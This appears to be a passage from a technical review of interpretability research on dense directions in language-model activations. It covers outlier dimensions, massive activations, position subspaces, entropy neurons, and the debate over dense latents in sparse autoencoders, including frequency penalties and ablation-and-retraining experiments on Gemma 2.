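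If such a dimension were constant, it would raise all similarities but mostly preserve their order. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by removing the top dimensions and recomputing the similarities. The new similarities explained only 3% of the variance in the originals with one dimension removed from XLNet's final layer, and 23% with three removed from GPT-2's. So the dimensions do vary, but their extreme values often occurred on the first token of the input or on full stops. Variation of that kind is large and sparse, because it doesn't involve most tokens. Zeroing the dominant dimensions in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet also barely changed the models' predictions.

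*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger effects in newer models. It examines the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 50,000 fragments of Wikipedia text. It counts a dimension as an outlier if its median value is among the top 1% of all values in the layer by size, so each outlier is extreme on at least half of the inputs. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers among several thousand dimensions.

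| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, outliers set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemma 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |

Accuracy here means how often the model's top prediction is the actual next token. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the outlier dimensions, most models predicted a handful of very common tokens such as "the" and "in". They conclude that these dimensions raise the scores of frequent words, and that the other dimensions can override this effect when a rarer word fits.

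Models use outlier dimensions of this kind on most inputs. It is less clear whether these dimensions do more than add a constant offset, because setting a constant preference for common words to zero would cause the same losses. In Pythia 12B, the values of several outlier dimensions correlated with the frequency of the predicted word much more than those of ordinary dimensions did, which suggests that some of the preference varies between inputs.

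Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) give stronger evidence for a varying frequency signal in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. In the last layer of Pythia 410M, they found neurons that move the model's output towards or away from the overall word frequencies in its training data. Replacing such a neuron's value with its average changed the loss, and the change was smaller when they held the output fixed along the frequency direction. The network therefore uses variation along that direction, though the experiment does not measure the share of tokens on which it does so.

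### Massive activations

Massive activations are much larger than the values above, but they occur on very few tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) fed short sentences to LLaMA2-7B and found at most four massive activations among the about 40,000 values in a layer. The largest was about 2,600, and the median size of all the values was 0.2. The massive activations always appeared in the same two dimensions, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break.

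A dimension that is active on at most two tokens in a text of 4,096 has a density of at most 0.05%, but it can still account for most of the variance. If it is 2,600 on two tokens and zero on the rest, its variance is about 3,300. If each of the other 4,095 dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.5, their variances add up to only about 1,000. The top principal component would then have roughly three quarters of all the variance because of two tokens. Its excess kurtosis would be about 2,000, which would show that the variance comes from rare, extreme values.

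*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) gives a general bound for the version without centring. Suppose one token's squared length is $c$ times that of all other tokens combined, and a share $\alpha$ of the others' squared length lies along its direction. The top singular direction then has at least

$$\frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}$$

of the total. With $c = 3$ this is 75% even if $\alpha = 0$, when the other tokens have nothing in common with the massive one.

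Massive activations are also nearly constant. Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the four values only in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero made LLaMA2-7B's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, infinite on all three test corpora and cut its average accuracy on question-answering tasks from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages had almost no effect, and perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47. The values act as fixed biases, but they appear on only two tokens, so an autoencoder could not absorb them into a bias added to every token and would need a sparse latent for those two.

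Massive activations affect the other tokens through attention. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so the head has to attend to something even when no token has useful information for it. It then attends to the tokens with massive activations, which researchers call attention sinks, and copies nearly the same vector to every token. A bias term can absorb this contribution. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 whose heads had an extra learned key and value to serve as a bias, and it performed as well as the standard model without developing massive activations.

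In some vision models, such as DINOv2 with registers, the massive activations occur in a register token instead. Setting all the registers to their average values at every layer changed classification accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

Later studies have traced where the values come from. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that they emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the cause to one channel in the input of one MLP block. When that channel passes a certain value, the block's output approaches a mixture of a few columns of its weight matrix, and those columns already have the shape of a massive activation. Newer models still have massive activations, and *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports values in Gemma 3 above 65,536,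 the limit of float16.

Massive activations should not count as evidence for dense features. They occur in different dimensions from outlier features, which are dimensions with large values on many tokens. Using an older definition of outlier features, Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none was a dimension with massive activations.

### Position in the text

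Position is a better candidate because every token has one. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, isolated it by averaging. For the token at position $t$ of text $c$, they write

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t} .$$

Here $\text{pos}_t$ is the average over all texts at position $t$, minus the overall mean $\mu$. The vector $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average over text $c$, minus $\mu$, and the last term is the remainder.

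In GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2, the position vectors occupied a space of only about 9 to 13 dimensions and traced a smooth curve, often a spiral. They were almost perpendicular to the text averages in GPT-2, and less so in Llama 2. *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* (2023) found a similar structure in a 128-dimensional transformer. Averaging 1,000 sentences by position produced a helix in three dominant dimensions.

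The strength of the signal varied widely between models. Song and Zhong divided the largest singular value of the position vectors by that of the centred activations. The ratio was 0.76 to 0.84 for GPT-2, about 0.3 for BLOOM and 0.07 to 0.21 for Llama 2. A single extreme vector can inflate this ratio, and GPT-2 has massive activations on its first token, so its ratio would be too high if that token is included. This does not affect the smoothness measurement, because they scaled the position vectors to equal length for it.

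Averages also don't show whether every token has the signal. A sparse feature that marks the opening of a news article would change the averages at early positions even if it were inactive in nine out of ten texts. Probes avoid this problem by predicting each token's position from its activation vector. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) applied them to small text encoders that receive position information in different ways. When the model added a position vector to each token at the start, the probe explained 99% of the variance in position in the first two layers, 82% in the second-to-last, and less than 40% in the final layer.

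With rotary embeddings, which Llama 2 uses, the probe never explained more than 32%. Rotary models rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position, instead of adding a position vector to the residual stream. Position still affects the activations indirectly. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) reports that the same token's activation vectors at different positions diverge more with each layer, though that divergence need not lie along a few fixed directions.

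Models with added position vectors carry a varying position signal on essentially every token, confined to a small subspace. The case for an absolute-position subspace is much weaker in rotary models, although they may well track something more local, such as the distance from the last full stop.

### Directions the output layer almost ignores

A language model's last step multiplies the normalised activation vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The singular values of $W_U$ measure how strongly each direction affects the logits. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) studies the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values in LLaMA2 (256 of 5,120 in the 13-billion-parameter model) and calls them "dark".

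A model could keep information that is always relevant in such a subspace with little effect on the next prediction. Cancedda began with roughly this idea, that models might store features of the whole text there. Removing the dark part of the residual stream after an early layer raised the loss sharply, but mainly because it disrupted the attention sink. One early MLP block writes a very large, almost entirely dark vector to the first token, and later attention heads rely on it.

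Cancedda confirmed this by swapping the dark parts of the activations between different texts, token by token. The first token is the same in every text, so the swap left its dark part unchanged, and the loss no longer rose sharply. When he removed the dark part from the first token alone, the loss rose sharply again.

The largest signal in the dark subspace is therefore a massive activation, constant and confined to very few tokens. But the experiment does not rule out dense signals on the other tokens, because Cancedda swapped tokens at the same position, and any dark component that depended only on position would have stayed the same.

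### How the network adjusts its confidence

Stolfo and colleagues found a varying signal in the same part of the space. Some neurons in the last MLP block have unusually large output weights that point almost entirely into directions $W_U$ ignores. In GPT-2 Small there are only about a dozen such directions, with singular values near zero. These neurons seem to do nothing, yet training penalises large weights and would be expected to shrink them if they were useless. They work through the normalisation just before $W_U$:

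1. The neuron adds a multiple of its output direction $v$ to the residual stream, which makes the activation vector longer.
2. The normalisation divides the vector by a measure of its length, so all its other components shrink.
3. $W_U$ ignores $v$ and reads only the other components, so all the logits shrink by about the same factor.
4. The softmax turns the smaller logits into more even probabilities. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the model is less confident.

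In symbols, write the vector as $r + a v$, where $v$ has unit length and is perpendicular to $r$. With RMSNorm, the simpler normalisation in LLaMA2, and $n$ dimensions,

$$\text{logits} \approx \frac{\sqrt{n}\; W_U r}{\sqrt{\|r\|^2 + a^2}} .$$

If $\|r\| = 10$, raising $a$ from 0 to 10 multiplies every logit by 0.71. A logit difference of 4 between two candidate tokens falls to 2.8, and the probability of the more likely token falls from 98% to 94%.

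The formula also shows that a large constant offset in $a$ lets small variations raise or lower confidence according to their sign. If $a$ starts at 0, changing it by either +2 or −2 lengthens the vector from 10 to 10.2. If $a$ is usually 10, the same changes give lengths of 15.6 and 12.8.

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's value with its average and measured the change in loss with and without freezing the normalisation's divisor. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, freezing made no significant difference. For six of the suspected confidence neurons, known as entropy neurons, freezing removed much of the change in loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. The team found similar neurons in larger models, including Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

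When 100 tokens appear twice in a row, GPT-2 Small becomes very confident during the second copy, and several entropy neurons change their activity. Capping one of them at its average activity from the first copy reduced the entropy of the output, which measures the model's uncertainty, by up to 70%. The neuron normally lowers the model's confidence, which slightly increases the loss on correct predictions and greatly reduces it on confident mistakes.

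*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) provides a strong test of whether confidence neurons act through normalisation, because it removed the normalisation itself. In the original GPT-2 Medium, replacing the activations of the top three confidence neurons with their mean lowered entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version fine-tuned to work without normalisation, the same ablation changed neither. However, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, so these neurons probably do not explain the change in confidence that post-training causes.

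Unlike those of massive activations, the effects of confidence neurons survive the averaging test, because the network uses variation in these neurons that a bias term cannot supply. It is less certain that confidence neurons are dense. Every prediction has some level of confidence, but the neuron in the repeated-text experiment might be strongly active only in particular situations, and Stolfo and colleagues selected neurons by their weights and effects rather than by how often they fire.

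## Early reports of dense latents and attempts to remove them

Averages and ablations can show that a network uses a direction, but not how often that direction is active. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can measure this for every latent, and in 2024 several teams noticed that a few of their latents were active far more often than the rest. Many of these latents had no obvious meaning, so the teams suspected that the autoencoder was causing them. In 2025 one of the teams changed its autoencoder's training loss to get rid of dense latents.

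### Four recurring latents in GPT-2 Small

The most specific early report is in an appendix to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an OpenAI paper by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024). They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, three quarters of the way through the network, using 64-token stretches of text. When they examined the densest latents by hand in autoencoders of different sizes, they repeatedly found the same four.

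| Latent | Density | When it is active |
|---|---|---|
| Late position | about 40% | More and more towards the end of the text |
| Early position | about 35% | More and more towards the start, except on the first token |
| First token | about 30% | Usually 14.6 to 14.8 on the first token, much smaller values elsewhere |
| Repetition | about 20% | Most strongly in series of dates, chapter numbers, chess moves and other repetitive text |

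The two position latents are the easiest to accept as real. GPT-2 adds a position vector to every token, and Song and Zhong found that position occupies a small subspace of its activations, so an autoencoder that reconstructs those activations well should have latents like these. Gao and colleagues thought both latents would be active on more tokens if the TopK rule did not cut off their smaller values, so their measured densities are probably too low.

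The first-token latent looks much more like an artefact. Only one token in 64 (1.6%) is a first token, so at a density of 30%, about 95% of the latent's firings are on other tokens. Gao and colleagues found no pattern in those firings and conjectured that they were interference, caused by other activation vectors that happen to overlap slightly with the first-token direction. This fits what is known about massive activations. In most layers of GPT-2 Small, the first token's vector is more than ten times as long as the others, and massive activations are nearly constant. Being a first token is therefore a sparse property, and the latent is dense only because it also fires weakly on other tokens.

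The repetition latent is harder to classify. Its strongest activations are clearly about repetition, but a random sample of all its activations looks unrelated. The weak activations could again be interference. They could also be low values of a quantity that every token has, such as how well the preceding text predicts what comes next, which would be hard to recognise from a few examples. GPT-2 Small could use such a quantity, since it becomes much more confident when text repeats.

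Gao and colleagues also found pairs of latents among the ten densest whose directions were nearly opposite, with cosine similarity close to −1. The first-token and repetition latents always seemed to have an opposite, and the less dense latent in a pair never seemed interpretable. The researchers conjectured that the pairs were "symptoms of optimization failure", in which the second latent cancels spurious activations of the first. If the first-token latent fires with a value of 3 in the middle of a sentence, its opposite can also fire with a value of 3 to cancel it, but this uses two of the limited number of latents that the autoencoder can activate at once.

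Cancellation requires both latents to fire on the same token, so it can't explain the pairs in *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, where paired latents never fire together. It may still explain the pairs in GPT-2 Small, since Gao and colleagues did not report how often those fired together. The main alternative is that each pair covers the positive and negative halves of one line, which a later theory derives from the training objective.

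Some dense latents come from a large sparsity budget. GPT-2 Small's activation vectors have 768 dimensions, and as $k$ approaches 768, an autoencoder can do well by learning the $k$ directions with the most variance and using them on nearly every token, much like principal component analysis. Gao and colleagues looked for such solutions by measuring the average density of the 768 densest latents. The solutions began to appear around $k = 256$ and were clear at $k = 512$. Their latents were noticeably harder to interpret, and removing one affected more than a few of the model's predictions. With 2,048 latents and $k = 512$, a quarter of the latents are active on each token, so the average density is 25% whatever the network represents.

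### Frequent latents in newer designs

The next reports came from comparisons between autoencoder designs. In 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team compared the standard L1 design with TopK and with gated autoencoders, which decide separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. The team presented the results as preliminary. It counted the latents above each of two density thresholds, both well below the 10% cut-off this report uses for dense latents.

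| Autoencoder | L0 | Latents above 1% density | Latents above 0.1% density |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 50$ | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, $k = 20$ | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard (L1) | 38 | 13 | 360 |

With $k = 20$, the TopK autoencoder had four times as many latents with activation frequencies above 1% as the standard autoencoder, even though it used about half as many latents per token. Anthropic reported that TopK and gated autoencoders both have more dense latents than the standard design. For gated autoencoders, the counts support this at a threshold of 0.1% but not at 1%.

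Larger budgets worried the team more. A run with $k = 100$ had dozens of latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens, most of them uninterpretable, and some runs had several that fired on between 20% and 50% of tokens with no clear explanation. But the densest latents in a run with $k = 20$ and 256,000 latents did not seem pathological. The team concluded that frequently firing latents are a common result of the newer designs and that the remedy is a smaller budget.

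*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced JumpReLU autoencoders, reported a similar pattern in Gemma 2 9B. JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders tended to have more latents above 10% density than gated ones. These latents were less interpretable than the rest, though the gap was smaller in sparser autoencoders. They made up fewer than 80 of the roughly 131,000 latents in a dictionary (under 0.06%), but 80 such latents would account for at least eight of the latents active on an average token.

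The difference between designs is probably due in part to how each penalises activity. An L1 penalty grows with both the size and the frequency of activations, so it heavily penalises a latent with large values on many tokens. TopK and the L0 penalty used with JumpReLU ignore size, so they penalise a strong, frequent latent no more than a weak one of the same frequency. In a forum reply, Rajamanoharan guessed that returning to an L1 penalty would resolve the problem of frequent latents in JumpReLU autoencoders, because gated autoencoders are roughly JumpReLU autoencoders with an L1 loss, but the team had not checked. An L1 penalty also shrinks every activation and worsens reconstruction, which is why researchers had abandoned it.

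Even if this explanation is right, the dense latents could be either real features that the L1 penalty had been suppressing or noise that the newer penalties allow.

### A penalty on frequency

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, published an attempt to remove frequent latents directly. They started from the fact that L0 is the sum of the densities $d_i$. A penalty of strength $\lambda$ on L0 therefore depends only on their total, so ten latents that each fire on 20% of tokens add the same penalty as 200 latents that each fire on 1%.

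Their remedy adds a term proportional to the mean squared density. In the notation used here, and up to constants, the new penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_i d_i\left(1 + \frac{d_i}{d_0}\right),$$

where $d_0$ is the density at which the second term becomes as large as the first. For latents far below $d_0$ the penalty is almost the same as L0, and for latents far above it the cost grows with the square of the density. With $d_0 = 0.1$, the ten latents at 20% now cost $6\lambda$ and the 200 latents at 1% cost $2.2\lambda$. Before, each group cost $2\lambda$.

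The effect on training shows up in the thresholds. In a JumpReLU autoencoder, Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the gradient of the expected loss with respect to latent $i$'s threshold $\theta_i$ as

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \left(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid \pi_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\right) p_i(\theta_i).$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the latent's value before the threshold applies, $p_i$ is the probability density of that value, and $I_i$ measures how much the reconstruction would worsen if tokens right at the threshold stopped activating the latent. Training moves the threshold until the bracket is zero, where the benefit of one more firing equals $\lambda$. The L0 penalty adds the same $\lambda$ per firing for every latent, while the new penalty adds $\lambda(1 + 2d_i/d_0)$. With $d_0 = 0.1$, the penalty for each additional firing is $1.06\lambda$ for a latent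 that fires on 0.3% of tokens and $9\lambda$ for one that fires on 40%.

Smith and colleagues also considered penalising the squared densities alone, which would avoid the extra setting $d_0$. The mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so for a fixed L0 this penalty minimises the variance of the densities. However, it hardly penalises very rare latents, and the resulting autoencoder has neither frequent latents nor rare ones.

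They trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, using two values of $d_0$ chosen to suppress latents with densities above about 10%. The penalty largely eliminated the high-frequency latents and left the shape of the rest of the density histogram about the same. At a given L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary L0 penalty but compared well with TopK and gated autoencoders.

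Reconstruction may have worsened only slightly because the frequent latents contributed little to it, or because other latents made up for their loss. In line with the second possibility, Smith and colleagues warned that the penalty might split each frequent latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. They suspected that the same might be happening in gated autoencoders, in which case the low counts of frequent latents in that design would not be evidence of a better dictionary.

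### Why interpretability scores should count frequency

Smith and colleagues used automated interpretability scores to judge whether the new autoencoders were easier to understand. A language model reads texts that activate a latent to various degrees, along with some that don't activate it, and writes an explanation of the latent. It then uses the explanation to estimate the latent's peak activation in new texts. The score is the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values, so 1 means the model ranked the texts correctly and 0 means the explanation didn't help.

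The usual summary is the plain average over latents, which gives a latent active on half of all tokens the same weight as one active on a millionth of them. Smith and colleagues argue that the average should reflect what a researcher meets when reading the active latents on a typical piece of text. If latent $i$ has score $s_i$, the frequency-weighted average is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_i d_i s_i}{\sum_i d_i},$$

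which is the expected score of a latent picked at random from all the firings. They illustrate the problem with a deliberately bad autoencoder. A huge number of its latents each respond to one particular pair of adjacent tokens, and a few others, one for each dimension, reconstruct everything else. Its plain average would be excellent, although the latents doing nearly all the work would explain nothing.

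The illustrative autoencoder from earlier, in which 105 of 16,384 latents are dense and account for 30% of all firings, shows the same effect at a realistic scale. Suppose that the sparse latents score 0.8 and the dense ones 0.1, and that a frequency penalty then splits each dense latent into four, each firing a quarter as often.

| Dictionary | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with 105 dense latents scoring 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
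| Each dense latent split into four, all scoring 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Each dense latent split into four, all scoring 0.4 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

None of this changes the plain average much. Random samples of latents are also likely to miss the dense ones. If dense latents make up 0.06% of a dictionary, a sample of 100 has only a 6% chance of including any. Anthropic's raters scored 100 latents without knowing which design each came from and saw no clear difference between the designs, but a sample that small could easily have missed the dense latents. The team also examined the densest latents of one run separately.

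The weighted average drops by a quarter when the dense latents are uninterpretable, and splitting them raises it only if the pieces are easier to describe. The weighting also ignores how strongly each latent activates, but weighting by each latent's share of the total activation would correct this.

Smith and colleagues found no clear pattern in the plain averages. On the weighted scores, autoencoders with the frequency penalty tended to do better than ordinary JumpReLU ones, though gated autoencoders seemed best when few latents were active. The weighted score fell as L0 rose for most designs, but with the frequency penalty it began to rise again at high L0, and the team had no good explanation. More frequent latents had lower scores on average at every level of sparsity, but the autoencoders with the frequency penalty still had some relatively frequent latents that were interpretable.

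A low score is weak evidence that a latent is meaningless, because the method relies on a language model recognising a pattern in a few dozen examples. The model could easily miss a direction that tracks position, or one that makes sense only together with several others. Other measures can give scores that are too high. Gao and colleagues noticed that extremely dense latents scored as easy to explain on their measure, which checks only whether a latent is on or off. The explanation "always active" is correct 90% of the time for a latent that fires on 90% of tokens.

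### The objection to removing them

A reader of the post objected that frequent latents might be basis directions for a dense subspace, or for a common feature with several dimensions. Each latent would then look meaningless on its own, because the meaning belongs to the whole subspace. Splitting these latents into rarer ones would move the dictionary further from the network's features, even as interpretability scores rose.

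Suppose a frequency penalty replaced the late-position latent in GPT-2 Small with separate latents for late positions in news articles, computer code and dialogue, each active on less than 10% of tokens. Each would be easy to describe, and the weighted score would improve, as in the last row of the table above. But if GPT-2 Small tracks position as one quantity across all kinds of text, the original latent described the model better.

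The objector also found the penalty arbitrary. The ordinary sparsity loss is based on the idea that a good dictionary gives a short description of each activation vector, and it isn't obvious why the spread of the densities should matter as well. A short calculation strengthens this criticism. If we record which latents are active on each token with an efficient code that treats the latents as independent, a latent with a density of 0.3% takes about 9.8 bits per firing, because each firing is unexpected, while a latent with a density of 40% takes about 2.4. If short descriptions are the goal, a firing of a frequent latent should therefore be penalized less than a firing of a rare one, but the frequency penalty does the opposite. This calculation leaves out the bits needed to record how strongly each latent fires.

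Smith and colleagues had anticipated much of this objection. Their post allowed that frequent latents might be meaningful directions not yet interpreted, or that only some might be legitimate, in which case a loss based only on frequency would penalize both kinds. In reply to the objection, they agreed that a pathology of that kind was quite plausible. They had shared the method as an idea for others to build on, without claiming it was superior, and would probably have checked it further had they not been moving away from SAE research.

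The team conceded less to the criticism that its training procedure was arbitrary. It argued that an ad hoc procedure is acceptable as long as the evaluation measures what researchers care about, and that many such procedures work well in machine learning. The objector agreed with the principle but doubted that automated interpretability scores measure the right thing, which I think is their main disagreement.

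The answer also depends on what a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is for. In the same discussion, Marks, another interpretability researcher, was content to treat SAEs as a fancy clustering tool with a loose connection to the model's mechanisms. Several clear latents may well be more useful for that purpose than a single obscure one. But a penalty that prevents dense latents doesn't help researchers find out whether the network has dense features.

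### Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a large public suite of autoencoders and related tools for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the whole suite was trained with a frequency penalty that prevented high-frequency latents from forming.

The technical report by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describes two penalties. The main one holds the number of active latents near a target $L_0^\star$:

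$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\left(\|f(x)\|_0 - L_0^\star\right)^2,$$

where $\|f(x)\|_0$ is the number of latents active on the input $x$. Despite the square, this term has no preference between a few frequent latents and many rare ones. A second penalty, which the report describes only in words, targets the frequent latents. With an aggressive version of it, McDougall and colleagues could eliminate every latent above 10% density, measured on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Among the latents that remained, the more frequent ones were still slightly less interpretable.

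Counting the dense latents in such an autoencoder therefore cannot show whether Gemma 3 has dense features. If Gemma 3 uses some direction on every token and no latent may fire on more than 10% of tokens, the autoencoder must either use at least ten latents to cover that direction or leave part of the variation in the reconstruction error. Researchers looking for dense features in Gemma 3 would do better to train autoencoders without the frequency penalty or to examine the activations directly.

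Sun and colleagues removed the dense directions from Gemma 2's activations instead of changing the training loss. They then trained a new autoencoder to see whether it would still produce dense latents.

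## Removing the dense subspace of Gemma 2 and retraining

Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the dense latents from Gemma 2 2B's activations and retrained the autoencoder, which then learned very few dense latents. If training produced dense latents whatever the data, it would be expected to replace the removed ones. The result links dense latents to a particular part of the activations, but that part could still contain many sparse features that share a direction.

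### The experiment

The activations came from the residual stream at layer 25, the last layer of the model. Sun and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on a billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The procedure was:

1. Train an autoencoder on the original activations and find its dense latents.
2. Remove the space spanned by the dense latents from every activation vector, and train a second autoencoder on the result.
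3. As a control, remove the space spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents from the original activations, and train a third autoencoder.

They did this with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the space to be removed, each activation vector becomes

$$x' = x - QQ^\top x .$$

Every token now has a coefficient of zero along every direction in that space, so the new autoencoder has nothing to reconstruct there.

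At both dictionary sizes, the autoencoder trained without the dense subspace had far fewer high-density latents than the other two. Sun and colleagues plot the density distributions, but they describe the result more strongly in some places than in others. They write "much fewer" in the results section and "virtually no dense latents" in the introduction, while the abstract of *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, the earlier workshop version, says that no new ones appeared.

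Sun and colleagues chart dense-latent counts during training on a scale that reaches only a few dozen. By contrast, the JumpReLU autoencoder with about 16,000 latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public suite for Gemma 2, has about 105 dense latents at the same layer. The number of dense latents therefore depends on the autoencoder, even if the directions they cover come from the model.

### What the result rules out

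The autoencoders that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small with $k = 512$ illustrate the kind of artefact this experiment can detect. With $k$ this large, they behaved much like principal component analysis, and their reconstruction error depended much less on dictionary size than it did at smaller values of $k$. If we removed some of the dense directions and retrained such an autoencoder, it would still have spare active latents and would probably use them for the directions with the next most variance, so new dense latents would replace the old ones. This did not happen in Gemma 2.

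A TopK autoencoder activates a fixed number of latents on every token, which makes this absence more informative. If the original autoencoder had 40 dense latents, each active on 20% of tokens, they would account for eight of the active latents on an average token. After the removal, the new autoencoder would still have to activate eight others in their place. It could have used a few very active latents, but it spread the activity over many, nearly all of them below the 10% cut-off.

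The control shows that removing just any set of latents does not have this effect, but it matches only the number of latents removed. If the 40 dense latents form 20 opposed pairs, they span about 20 dimensions, while 40 unrelated sparse latents span 40. The control therefore probably removed more dimensions, but it may have removed much less variance. Stolfo, Wu and Sachan (2025) reported in *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* that dense latents align with the main directions of variance in the residual stream. Sun and colleagues later found this only partly true, because one opposed pair covers most of the first principal component but the other dense latents have little of their length in the top five components. A control that removed the same amount of variance through sparse latents would show whether variance alone explains the difference.

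Setting the coefficients to zero also removed any constant offset in the dense subspace. The dense latents that align with $b_{\text{dec}}$ might only be correcting an offset that $b_{\text{dec}}$ failed to learn. If setting the coefficients to their averages instead brought dense latents back, those latents would be supplying a constant rather than tracking something that changes from token to token.

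Some dense variation could also remain despite the lack of new dense latents. A direction that varies on every token, but too weakly to pass a latent's threshold often, would not show up as a dense latent.

### The antipodality score

The dense latents also have an unusual geometry. To measure how closely a latent comes to having an exact opposite, Sun and colleagues define an antipodality score for each latent $i$:

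$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \text{sim}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}, W_{\text{enc}}^{(j)}\right)\cdot \text{sim}\!\left(W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}, W_{\text{dec}}^{(j)}\right).$$

Here $\text{sim}$ is cosine similarity, $W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}$ is the vector of encoder weights that determines when latent $i$ fires, and $W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. If both similarities are −0.95, the score is 0.90.

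Two latents represent one line only if their encoder directions and their decoder directions are both opposed. If only the decoder directions are opposed, the latents may respond to unrelated properties that happen to share a line, and their score is zero if the encoders are perpendicular. If the encoders are nearly the same, the latents fire on the same tokens and cancel each other, and the score is negative. When both pairs are opposed, one latent fires when the activation lies far enough in one direction along the line, and the other when it lies far enough in the opposite direction.

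Two identical latents would also have a product of 1, so Sun and colleagues plotted the encoder and decoder similarities separately. Scores near 1 occurred only where both similarities were close to −1. High scores are also very unlikely by chance. For random vectors in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, even the best match among 16,384 latents would typically score below 0.01.

In the Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 25, the score rises strongly with density. Most dense latents score above 0.9, especially those that fire on more than 30% of tokens. Since neither similarity can exceed 1 in size, a score above 0.9 means that both the encoder and the decoder vectors are within about 26° of being exactly opposite. The trend also appears in:

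- the Gemma Scope JumpReLU autoencoder for layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B;
- a TopK autoencoder for layer 25 of the same model;
- a TopK autoencoder for layer 11 of GPT-2.

After the GPT-2 result, Gao and colleagues' suspicion that opposed latents cancel each other's mistakes looks like the less likely explanation. Latents must fire together to cancel, and those with opposed encoders can hardly do so unless their encoder biases are large and positive. However, Gao and colleagues studied an earlier layer of GPT-2 Small, so their pairs may have behaved differently.

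Pairing suggests that the network uses both signs of a direction, but it does not show that the direction carries a single feature. A signed sum of many sparse features also takes positive and negative values, and an autoencoder could represent it with the same two latents.

### Longer training and different seeds

Sun and colleagues counted dense latents throughout training for every autoencoder in the ablation experiment. All the counts levelled off within about the first 100,000 steps and stayed stable until training ended at around 200,000. If dense latents were a sign of unfinished training, their number should have kept falling. The autoencoders trained without the dense subspace also did not develop dense latents late in training.

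A plateau is weaker evidence against the other kind of optimisation failure, in which training settles early on a poor solution. Comparing random seeds is a better test, because each seed starts training from a different point. The workshop version found that the dense subspace is robust to the seed, although the individual latents are not, and this is stronger evidence. The retraining result also depends on this finding. If each run put its dense latents in a different subspace, removing one run's directions would not prevent the next run from producing its own.

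Sun and colleagues' explanation for the unstable latents is that dense latents are active together so often that a mixture of the true directions reconstructs the activations equally well. A small calculation shows why sparsity does not settle the choice. Take two independent signals along perpendicular directions, and cover each direction with an opposed pair of latents:

| Signals | Active latents per token, aligned with the signals | Active latents per token, rotated by 45° |
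|---|---|---|
| Both vary on every token | 2 | 2 |
| Each is present on 1% of tokens | 0.02 | about 0.04 |

Rotation nearly doubles the number of active latents for sparse signals, so training pushes the autoencoder toward the right directions. For dense signals, the number stays the same (ignoring thresholds), and the mixture the autoencoder learns can depend on the random seed.

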